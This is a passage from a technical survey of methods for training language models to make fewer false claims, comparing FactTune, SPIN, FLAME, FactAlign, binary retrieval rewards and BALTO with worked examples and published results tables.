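| A | Australia's capital (true); work began in 1913 (true); Edwin Lutyens designed it (false) | 2/3 = 0.67 | (1.00 + 0.60 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.68 |
| B | Australia's capital (true); work began in 1901 (false) | 1/2 = 0.50 | (1.00 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.80 |
| C | Australia's capital (true); work began in 1913 (true); Walter Burley Griffin designed it (true) | 3/3 = 1.00 | (1.00 + 0.60 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.68 |

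The Wikipedia scores give three pairs: C over A, C over B and A over B. The confidence scores give only two, B over A and B over C, because A and C tie. B ranks first despite its false date because it leaves out the designer, a subject on which the model has low confidence. The confidence score depends only on the question behind a claim, so the dates 1901 and 1913 get the same score. Training on these pairs therefore mainly affects which subjects the model raises, rather than which answers it gives.

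### FactTune's results

The best-known figures compare Wikipedia-scored FactTune on Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-chat, Meta's RLHF-trained version of the same model. FactTune's error rate, the share of its claims that were wrong, was 58% lower for biographies (10.5% against 25.2%) and 40% lower for medical answers (21.7% against 36.4%). The table gives right and wrong claims per answer, with the 2023 results beside those that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) published using larger test sets.

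| Llama-2-7B | Biographies, 2023 | Medical, 2023 | Biographies, 2024 | Medical, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 | 21.4 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 6.7 |
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 13.5 / 6.5 | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 19.3 / 2.8 | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| FactTune, confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 11.7 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 5.3 |

The abstract of the later version gives error-rate reductions of 53% and 50%. The results in that version support the 50% figure, but for biographies the error rate fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The 53% seems to be the share of the error rate that remained.

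Llama-2-chat is a general assistant, while each FactTune model was trained only on the task it was tested on. Applying FactTune to the chat model gives a fairer comparison and a smaller effect. In the 2023 version, the error rate fell by about a third for biographies and an eighth for medical answers. The gains carried over only weakly between subjects. In the 2024 version, training the chat model on medical answers raised its precision on biographies from 77.4% to 79.6%, compared with 82.1% after training on biographies.

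FActScore both ranked the training pairs and graded the results, so the models could have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. But human raters found a similar improvement. They judged 58.2% of the claims correct in biographies written by the Llama-1-7B SFT model, and 84.6% after FactTune.

The two scoring methods produced different kinds of answer. In 2023, Llama-2's biographies had about as few false claims with confidence scoring as with Wikipedia scoring, but a third fewer true ones. In the larger 2024 test, the biographies produced with confidence scoring were barely more precise than the chat model's (78.3% against 77.4%). But GPT-4 rated Llama-1's answers more fluent than the SFT model's in 75% of comparisons with confidence scoring, and in only 33% with Wikipedia scoring. The Wikipedia-scored biographies used simple sentences and did not always put events in order.

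In the main result, Llama-2 learned from its predecessor's answers rather than its own, because Llama-1-7B generated the sampled answers and supplied the confidence estimates.

### A model that judges its own claims

Asking the model whether a claim is true addresses the weakness in answer B, because the score then depends on the claim itself. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 to extract claims and questions, as in FactTune, then gives the model each question with a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False". It ranks the sampled answers for DPO by the average probability the model assigns to "True" across each answer's claims.

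The model was overconfident as a judge, so they first trained it for that role. They sampled several answers to each of about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and the BIG-bench test collection, compared them with gold answers, and trained the model to mark matching answers true and the others false. This calibration training needs a gold answer for every question, but the later ranking needs no reference text.

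Calibrated self-judgment raised Llama-2-7B's factual precision on biographies from 40.5% to 46.5%. Self-judgment without the calibration training reached 42.7%, the same as confidence-scored FactTune, which Zhang and colleagues reproduced with far fewer training prompts than the original. But the calibrated model also wrote longer biographies, in which true claims rose from 8.8 to 12.1 and false claims from 12.7 to 14.4.

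The method is meant for facts that a model has learned but sometimes gets wrong. If a model names Australia's capital as "Canberra" in some samples and "Sydney" in others, the pairs train it towards whichever answer it rates as more likely to be true. This strengthens the error if it rates "Sydney" higher. Checking the answers against Wikipedia would correct the ranking when the samples disagree, but it can't supply an answer that the model never samples.

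Zhang and colleagues also tested the judge by giving it the right option and a random wrong one from the same question and recording how often it assigned the right one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The calibrated judge scored 84.7% on common-sense questions but only 60.4% on medical exam questions and 59.0% on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Before calibration, the last two figures were 52.8% and 51.3%. So the judge is weakest where a model is most likely to be confidently wrong, and calibration training only partly fixes this.

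TruthfulQA accuracy nonetheless rose from 28.9% to 44.1% on multiple-choice questions. Better judgment probably doesn't explain all of that gain, because the model trained by the uncalibrated judge reached 43.2%, even though that judge picked the right option only 32.6% of the time. The choice of judge made a clearer difference on free-form answers, where the share of truthful answers rose from 50.4% to 55.1% with the calibrated judge and fell to 44.5% with the uncalibrated one.

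### Agreement without a judge

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ACPO, that uses neither a reference text nor gold answers. ACPO samples 30 answers, treats each sentence as a claim, and groups sentences with similar meanings. A sentence scores +1 if its group has at least two members and −1 otherwise. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected answer.

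On biographies, factual precision rose from 41.7% to 51.8% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 55.9% to 58.0% for Llama-3-8B. Phi-3's answers had about a quarter fewer claims, while Llama-3's had more. Chen and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the trained Phi-3 model. Its answers agreed with one another more (the average score rose from 1.27 to 2.30), but precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They attribute the fall to overfitting.

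A simplified loop shows how this can happen. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. If the next policy fits these rewards exactly, with β = 1, each round squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A policy that gives "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4 would give "Sydney" 0.69 after one round and 0.84 after two. The loop makes the model more certain of whichever answer it already favours, so a policy that started with the numbers reversed would become more accurate at the same rate.

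### FLAME's pilot: better answers, worse models

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested using more accurate answers from elsewhere as the preferred ones when a model's own answers contain errors. They generated biographies of 500 people, with and without retrieved passages in the prompt, and trained Llama-2-7B on them in several ways. They then tested the trained models on 183 other people, without retrieved passages.

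| Model | Factual precision | Right / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-backed preferred to own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

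Training on the retrieval-backed biographies made the model less accurate, even though they were much more accurate than the model's own. The effect was small with SFT and very large with DPO, after which the model made 34.9 false claims per biography. Only DPO on the model's own biographies improved on the pretrained model.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved text contained facts the model had not learned, and that training on them encouraged it to make claims it had no basis for, much like the unfamiliar SFT answers that Gekhman and colleagues studied. The pilot can't fully rule out another explanation. When the two responses in a pair come from different sources, DPO can widen the margin between them by learning any feature that distinguishes them. If retrieval-backed biographies contain more exact dates and titles, the model can learn to produce exact dates and titles without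 learning the correct ones. Pairs written and ranked from a single source offer fewer such shortcuts.

### SPIN: the model's answers as the rejected side

SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, uses the same form of pairs that did badly in the pilot. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from an SFT model and the dataset used to train it. The dataset's answer y is always preferred, and the rejected answer y′ is sampled from the current policy π_t. The new policy π minimises the average DPO loss, ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), with π_t as the reference model in the margin m. Each later round samples its rejected answers from the policy trained in the previous round.

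The main theorem states where this stops. It assumes that ℓ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Then:

- if π_t matches the data distribution, no other policy has a lower loss, for any β
- if it doesn't match, there is some β for which another policy does

If the two distributions match, y and y′ are interchangeable, so the average margin is zero for any new policy. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss is then at least ℓ(0), or 0.69, and leaving the policy unchanged achieves this minimum. If the distributions differ, moving the policy to the data distribution makes the average margin positive, which lowers the loss when β is small enough.

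For the logistic loss, an exact solution of one round gives

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · (p_data / π_t)^(1/β)

where p_data is the data distribution. Suppose the policy gives "Canberra" 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and "I don't know" 0.1, but the people who wrote the dataset often made the same mistake, so that their answers have probabilities 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. With β = 2, "Sydney" rises from 0.40 to 0.53 after one round and to 0.59 after two, on its way to 0.65. Every condition of the theorem holds, and the model becomes less truthful. Matching human text makes a model only as accurate as that text, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed target puts a ceiling on performance.

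In the SPIN experiments, the target responses came from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with OpenAI's models rather than written by people. Zephyr's SFT version was trained on 50,000 UltraChat prompts, and its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with smaller gains each round. After two rounds, SPIN had overtaken a DPO model trained on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4.

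One of the six tests was TruthfulQA, where the score rose by more than 10%. An example about commuting in Southampton suggests how. The original model stated that 55% of commuters drive and 23% take public transport, figures it had probably made up. The target answer began with a disclaimer about having no current data, then mentioned buses. After one round, the model gave the same disclaimer and no percentages. It had learned the target's caution, which is useful, but nobody checked whether its remaining claims about Southampton were true.

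SPIN may have avoided the damage seen in the FLAME pilot because its preferred answers came from data the model had already trained on. The two results are also hard to compare because Chen and colleagues did not measure factual precision in long answers.

### Self-rewarding training and false claims

SPIN needs a target answer for every prompt. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed that need by having the model grade its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each one out of 5, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a DPO pair.

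The grading instructions award up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for truth. A confident, well-organised answer can therefore earn full marks even if it contains false claims.

Over three models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became a better judge, agreeing with human rankings of two answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But its answers became 2.3 times as long, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell modestly in both rounds of training on self-made pairs, from 35.5% to 33.1% and then 31.9%, though Yuan and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as roughly maintained. Self-grading also helped little with mathematics, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to correct by grading individual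 steps.

FLAME measures this more directly, because Lin and colleagues built their baseline on the same procedure. One round with Llama-2-70B raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, but the number of true claims only from 21.1 to 24.6.

### FLAME's two stages

FLAME changes both stages of that baseline. In each stage, it first prompts the model to separate instructions that call for facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

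In FLAME's SFT stage, human-written answers remain the targets for instructions that aren't fact-based. For fact-based instructions, the pretrained model generates the targets, prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers. This keeps the fine-tuning data free of facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

In the DPO stage, the SFT model writes four answers to each instruction and grades them for helpfulness, as in self-rewarding training. For fact-based instructions, a separate checker with access to retrieved text measures the share of correct claims in each answer, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares form an additional pair. Lin and colleagues drop this pair if the two answers' helpfulness grades differ by more than half a point. DPO then trains on both sets of pairs together.

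The win rate in the table is against the standard AlpacaEval baseline. The last two columns give factual precision on AlpacaEval's fact-based instructions and on FAVA, another set of questions that require knowledge.

| Llama-2-70B | Win rate | Biographies: precision | Biographies: right / wrong claims | AlpacaEval facts | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
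| The same, then DPO for helpfulness (baseline) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| The same, then DPO for factuality only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| FLAME, SFT stage | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |

FLAME improved precision over the baseline by about six to seven points on all three tests without losing helpfulness. A model trained on factuality pairs alone, an approach that resembles FactTune, was nearly as precise but had a win rate of only 40.8%. FLAME's main advantage is therefore that it combines both kinds of pair.

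The biography results are less impressive when compared with other rows. The DPO stage raised false claims from 19.5 to 28.5 and left precision lower than it was after FLAME's SFT stage. The pretrained model, prompted with five example biographies, did better than all the post-trained models, with 53.1% precision and 13.5 false claims. FLAME reduced the harm that ordinary post-training does to factuality but did not eliminate it on this task. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA hardly changed. These are FLAME's published results, and a later section covers its retraining alongside other methods.

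### Self-made factuality pairs since 2025

More recent work selects self-made pairs more strictly. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on FLAME, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored them with VeriScore. For each prompt, they kept the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the two lengths differed by no more than 10%. They limited the length difference because accurate answers tend to be shorter, and the model would otherwise learn from DPO to write shorter answers.

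After a preliminary SFT stage, training on 3,700 such pairs raised average precision on six long-answer tests to 67.8%, from 45.0% for the original model. The number of supported claims also rose, from 23.5 to 25.7. But the win rate against the original model was only 37.8%, so the answers had become worse in ways that VeriScore doesn't measure.

Chen and colleagues therefore turned to on-policy training with GRPO, which compares several fresh samples for each prompt. The table gives averages over the same six tests for each reward.

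| Training after SFT | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on self-made pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and being judged better than the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

On-policy training with a reward for precision alone recovered some of the lost helpfulness, and adding a comparison with the original model's answer recovered the rest. Rewarding detail gave the best factuality scores but the lowest win rate. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early run replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker that only verifies claims would score that answer highly, whether the checker is used to rank pairs for DPO or to supply a reward.

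Other recent pipelines don't require the model being trained to write all the answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers sampled from models of three sizes. A small model trained on these pairs may learn from answers containing facts that are new to it, which the FLAME pilot suggests is risky.

### What replaces the human rater

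None of these methods needs people to compare answers during the main training, but each needs another way to decide which answer is better.

| Method | Preferred answer | What ranks it above the rejected one | Other material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune, Wikipedia | Model's sample | Share of claims that Wikipedia supports | A Wikipedia article on each subject |
| FactTune, confidence | Model's sample | Agreement among 20 answers to each question | GPT-3.5, to write the questions |
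| Self-Alignment for Factuality | Model's sample | The model's own true-or-false judgments | Gold answers for calibration; GPT-3.5 |
| ACPO | Model's sample | Agreement among 30 samples | A small sentence-comparison model |
| FLAME | Model's sample | A retrieval-backed checker, and the model's own grades | Reference texts; 3,200 human answers |
| SPIN | Dataset's answer | Nothing: the dataset always wins | A target answer for every prompt |
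| Self-rewarding training | Model's sample | The model's own grades | 3,200 human answers; human rankings |

Automatic ranking is much cheaper than human fact-checking, which took about nine minutes per biography and cost about $2,000 for 505 biographies in the annotation that Tian and colleagues cite. Automatic methods vary widely in speed. ACPO took 3.3 seconds to build one preference pair, compared with about 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracted and verified every claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues later cut the time VeriScore needs to check one answer against evidence from two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on a large cluster.

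For summaries, the source document can serve as the reference text. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic metrics, rather than one, to rank pairs of summaries for DPO training. This should help where the metrics make different mistakes, but an error they all share still produces a wrong training label.

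## True-or-false labels for long answers: FactAlign and a retrieval-checked reward

A single good-or-bad label suits a long answer poorly because its errors are usually few and scattered. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B's answers to questions about financial documents. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, but about two thirds of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Any single label on such an answer either penalises mostly true text or rewards a false claim.

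### FactAlign: a label for the answer and one for each sentence

Huang and Chen (2024) proposed FactAlign, which applies the KTO loss to both the whole answer and its individual sentences. An automatic checker supplies the labels at both levels. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits each sentence into atomic claims, rewrites them so that each stands alone, and writes search queries for them. A retriever finds up to three Wikipedia passages per query, with at most two searches per claim, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then marks the claim "Supported" or "Not Supported".

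FactAlign labels a whole answer good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence good only if all its claims are supported. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported, F1@100 equals 2S / (T + 100) when S is at most 100. An answer with no unsupported claims therefore needs more than 60 claims to count as good, while one with 100 supported claims counts as good even if nearly 40% of its claims are unsupported. (Huang and Chen's written formula for recall counts all claims rather than only supported ones, but their published scores fit the usual version.)

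Take an invented three-sentence answer about Canberra, with one false claim: Walter Burley Griffin, not Edwin Lutyens, designed the city.

| Sentence | Supported claims | Sentence label | Answer label | Combined push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is Australia's capital and lies inland." | 2 of 2 | good | bad | +0.058 |
| "Work began in 1913 to a design by Edwin Lutyens." | 1 of 2 | bad | bad | −0.108 |
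| "Parliament moved there in 1927." | 1 of 1 | good | bad | +0.058 |

Four of the five claims are supported, but F1@100 is 2 × 4 / 105 ≈ 0.08, so the answer gets a bad label mainly because it is short. The correct date, 1913, also gets a bad label because it shares a sentence with the false name.

The last column shows how strongly the first training step pushes each sentence's log-probability up or down. The combined loss is

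L = L_answer + 2 · L_sentence

where L_sentence is the average KTO loss over the sentences. Huang and Chen use β = 0.1 for the answer and 0.5 for the sentences. At the start of training, KTO's push is β/4 if good and bad labels have equal weights. The answer label therefore contributes −0.1/4 = −0.025 to every sentence, and each sentence label contributes 2 × (0.5/4) / 3 = 0.083 in its own direction.

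The sentence loss is an average, so its push on each sentence shrinks as the answer gets longer. In a ten-sentence answer, it equals the push from the answer label. In a longer answer, a bad answer label outweighs the good label on a true sentence, at least at first, so the sentence labels protect true statements least in the longest answers.

Preference pairs are harder to apply to individual sentences than true-or-false labels are. An answer's third sentence, for example, continues the question and the first two sentences, so DPO would need another sentence that continues the same text. A second sampled answer seldom provides one because its opening sentences are different, so developers would have to sample alternatives at every sentence break. KTO needs only a label for the existing sentence.

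Huang and Chen trained for three rounds. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 new prompts on each of 38 topics, the current model answered them, and the checker labelled the answers. They also included UltraFeedback, split into single labelled answers, because a model trained without this general data started to repeat itself.

### What FactAlign changed

The test prompts came from LongFact, a set of questions on the same 38 topics, and asked for as much detail as possible. The numbers of unsupported claims in the table are calculated from the average number of claims and the average precision.

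| Model | F1@100 | Claims per answer | Precision | Unsupported claims | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, after SFT | 61.7 → 86.5 | 67 → 135 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 15 → 28 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Phi-3-mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 82 → 107 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 21 → 23 | 6.58 → 6.63 |
| Llama-3-8B chat | 80.0 → 87.3 | 122 → 133 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 34 → 29 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

F1@100 rose a lot in all three models, but much of the gain came from longer answers. Gemma-2B made twice as many claims, including nearly twice as many unsupported ones. Only Llama-3-8B made fewer unsupported claims than before. F1@100 also penalizes short answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest precision in the study, 89.3%, but the lowest F1@100, 61.6, because it made only 52 claims per answer.

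The sentence labels helped maintain precision. After one round with only whole-answer labels, Gemma-2B's F1@100 was 73.1, but its precision had fallen from 77.4% to 73.3%. With sentence labels added, F1@100 was 77.1 and precision was 78.4%. Two more rounds added over nine points to F1@100 but only about one to precision. Leaving out UltraFeedback lowered precision to 65.7% after one round, a larger drop than leaving out the sentence labels caused. The sentence loss occasionally made training unstable, which Huang and Chen attribute to the small amount of data with sentence labels.

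The gains carried over to new topics, though not fully. When Huang and Chen trained on 19 of the topics, F1@100 was 76.5 on those and 72.2 on the other 19, compared with about 61 to 62 before training. Similar checkers produced both the labels and the scores, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy the checker. A later section compares these published figures with an independent retraining.

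### A single mark from a contradiction check

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) presents a method, first published in October 2025, that returns to a single label for the whole answer. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web passages, and 0 otherwise. The answer isn't penalized for claims that the passages don't mention.

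Training is on-policy, with a KL penalty. For each prompt, the current model writes eight answers, and Qwen3-32B checks each one for contradictions with eight passages from web pages that a search engine returned for the prompt. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are free of contradictions, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, all their advantages are zero.

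The table compares this with SFT and DPO on answers that VeriScore rated highly, and with on-policy training that uses VeriScore as a graded reward. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the average share of claims that FActScore marks as unsupported in biographies and descriptions of other, often obscure, subjects. For short answers, it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA and GPQA. All figures are percentages.

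| Model and training | Long answers: hallucination | Short answers: hallucination | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Graded reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
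| SFT | 63.8 | 69.2 | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
| Graded reward | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary reward | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The binary reward produced the lowest hallucination rates for both models. SFT and DPO trained on answers collected once at the start, so comparing them with the binary reward doesn't isolate the reward's effect. The graded reward is a better comparison. For Qwen3-8B, it reduced hallucination in long answers almost as much as the binary reward did, but it lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 12.5 points. That drop and a smaller one on Arena-Hard account for about four fifths of the fall in the ten-test average, so the graded reward mostly harmed open-ended answers and hardly affected mathematics or code.

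The binary reward also removed far more false claims than true ones. In Qwen3-8B's biographies, the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

### What the reward preserves, if the checker is right

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a theoretical result: training makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, from which DPO also starts, shows why. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Every error-free answer has r = 1, so all of them grow by the same factor and keep their relative probabilities. If the reference model gives a share p of its answers without errors, the optimal policy's share is

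p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.1 and the earlier reference probabilities of 0.5 for "Canberra", 0.4 for "Sydney" and 0.1 for "I don't know", the optimal policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.83, "I don't know" 0.17 and "Sydney" almost 0. If the reference probabilities were instead 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10, the optimal policy would answer "I don't know" 91% of the time. The reward can therefore teach a model to decline the questions it would get wrong, without anyone labelling those questions. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the PopQA questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per 100 questions, and its right answers fell from about 20 to 18.

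The guarantee covers individual answers, not the average level of detail. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is error-free 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. The optimal policy keeps the relative probabilities of the answers that pass, but short answers pass more often, so its answers get shorter on average.

The formula also describes an optimum that training doesn't reach. After training, more than a third of the claims in long answers were still unsupported. The model learned to write very short, uninformative answers when the KL coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. Under the formula, practically every failing answer would disappear at either setting, so it can't explain the difference.

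The result's most important assumption is that the checker is right, because the reward preserves the distribution of answers that pass the check, whether or not they are true. If the retrieved pages don't give an obscure person's birthplace, an invented one passes, and training raises its probability by the same factor as the true one. If an outdated page contradicts a correct answer, training suppresses that answer.

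### Why partial credit did worse, and a study where it did better

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* explains that a model can raise a graded score by making fewer or more generic claims, without becoming more useful. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* found a similar problem when it rewarded Qwen2.5-14B only for the average truthfulness of its claims. On one test, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

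A 0-to-10 factuality rating worked less well as a reward than the binary mark, because the model learned to write in styles that the checker favoured. Both rewards used the same checker, so this supports the explanation fairly directly. But turning VeriScore into a binary reward, with a pass mark of 0.5, still made answers worse, so a binary reward is not enough by itself. It also seems to matter that the retrieval-based checker looks for contradictions in the answer as a whole instead of scoring a list of extracted claims.

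Li and colleagues got a different result when they compared binary and graded rewards. Their prompts include reference documents, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the documents contradict it or don't support it. The binary reward is 1 only if the answer has no hallucinated claims, and the graded reward is the share of claims that are supported. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claims, and the second is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. The last column shows results for BALTO, their own token-level method.

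| Test and model | Binary | Graded | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B | 92.8 / 93.5 | 94.5 / 95.2 | 97.5 / 96.2 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 89.8 / 55.6 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 98.4 / 71.1 |
| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-8B | 90.2 / 39.1 | 91.7 / 51.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-4B | 97.8 / 96.3 | 88.0 / 92.8 | 99.0 / 96.2 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-4B | 89.8 / 21.3 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 94.0 / 56.7 |
| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 82.0 / 23.3 | 78.2 / 43.6 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

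The graded reward kept more detail than the binary one in five of the six comparisons and produced more hallucination-free answers in four of the six. With the binary reward, only about one in five of Qwen3-4B's answers on RAGTruth had as many claims as before.

Two differences in set-up probably explain much of the conflict. First, the objective Li and colleagues state has no KL penalty, and the contradiction-based reward also led to very short answers when its KL penalty was too weak. Second, Li and colleagues' binary reward fails an answer for any unsupported claim, which makes extra detail riskier. An all-or-nothing reward therefore seems to preserve detail only with a strong enough KL penalty, and perhaps only with a lenient checker.

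Counting claims may also understate the quality of the binary-trained model's answers. Li and colleagues had a separate judge model compare each baseline's answers with BALTO's. In three of four settings, the binary-trained model won more often against BALTO than the graded-trained model did (for example, 45% versus 37% for Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth). The judge didn't compare the two baselines directly, but this result is closer to the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

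A third study, *Only Say What You Know*, retrained four models with each reward and found little difference in VeriScore F1, averaged over five tests.

| Model | Before | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward had much effect on the two models from the original comparison. Removing false claims while keeping the true ones should raise F1, although F1 doesn't measure hallucination alone. The original study reported that change for Qwen3-8B on biographies, but the retrained model's F1 there rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. The original study's large reduction in false claims may therefore depend on details of the training set-up.

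### Penalising only the wrong words

BALTO assigns the reward within each answer. A checker marks the smallest piece of text that makes a claim false, so in the Canberra answer it would mark "Edwin Lutyens" but not "1913". Each hallucinated token gets an advantage of −1. Each token in a supported claim gets N⁻/N⁺, where N⁻ is the number of hallucinated tokens and N⁺ is the number of tokens in supported claims. All other tokens get zero. With 3 hallucinated tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, and the advantages sum to zero. An answer without errors contributes nothing, so training doesn't reward padding it with safe claims.

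BALTO had the highest share of answers without hallucination in all six comparisons. An answer counted as free of hallucination if it was faithful to the documents, even in ConFiQA, where the documents deliberately contradict real-world facts. Some answers still lost detail. On FinLLM-Eval, 58% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 42% of Qwen3-4B's had as many claims as before.

In tests on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-8B, both the precise marking and the balance mattered. When Li and colleagues penalised the whole false claim instead of only the wrong words, the share of answers without hallucination fell from 92.5% to 82.4%. Removing the positive advantages instead lowered the share to 78.2%, and the answers also lost detail. With a fixed +1 for every supported token, the answers kept much more detail, but only 49.6% were free of hallucination.

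Li and colleagues also offer two theorems. Under the first, BALTO's summed gradient varies less than that of whole-answer GRPO if four times the average of (N⁻)² is smaller than the answer's length T in tokens. The theorem assumes that all tokens' gradients have the same covariance and that their average correlation isn't negative. It ignores clipping, length normalisation and the variation between answers with different labels. For a 400-token answer, the condition requires fewer than 10 hallucinated tokens, but the average rate of 2.77% would give 11. BALTO's gradient may still vary less, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average norm of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the other reinforcement learning methods.

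The second theorem covers two extremes. When almost no answers are free of errors, whole-answer binary training has almost nothing to learn from, but BALTO can still correct individual words. A graded reward also helps, because it separates an answer with one error from one with five. When almost all answers are free of errors, the penalty for a rare failure grows without limit in the theorem, but with eight answers per prompt it can't exceed √7, or about 2.6.

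These methods are all sensitive to false alarms. When Li and colleagues randomly dropped 20% of the hallucinated-token labels, the share of FinLLM-Eval answers without hallucination fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When they instead labelled 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, the share fell to 76.5%. Human annotators who reviewed 90 samples agreed with only 81.3% of the checker's hallucination verdicts, though the checker caught 92.4% of the real hallucinations. False alarms do more harm when a single claim can determine the label for a whole answer. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of true claims, a 30-claim answer with no errors still fails 26% of the time.

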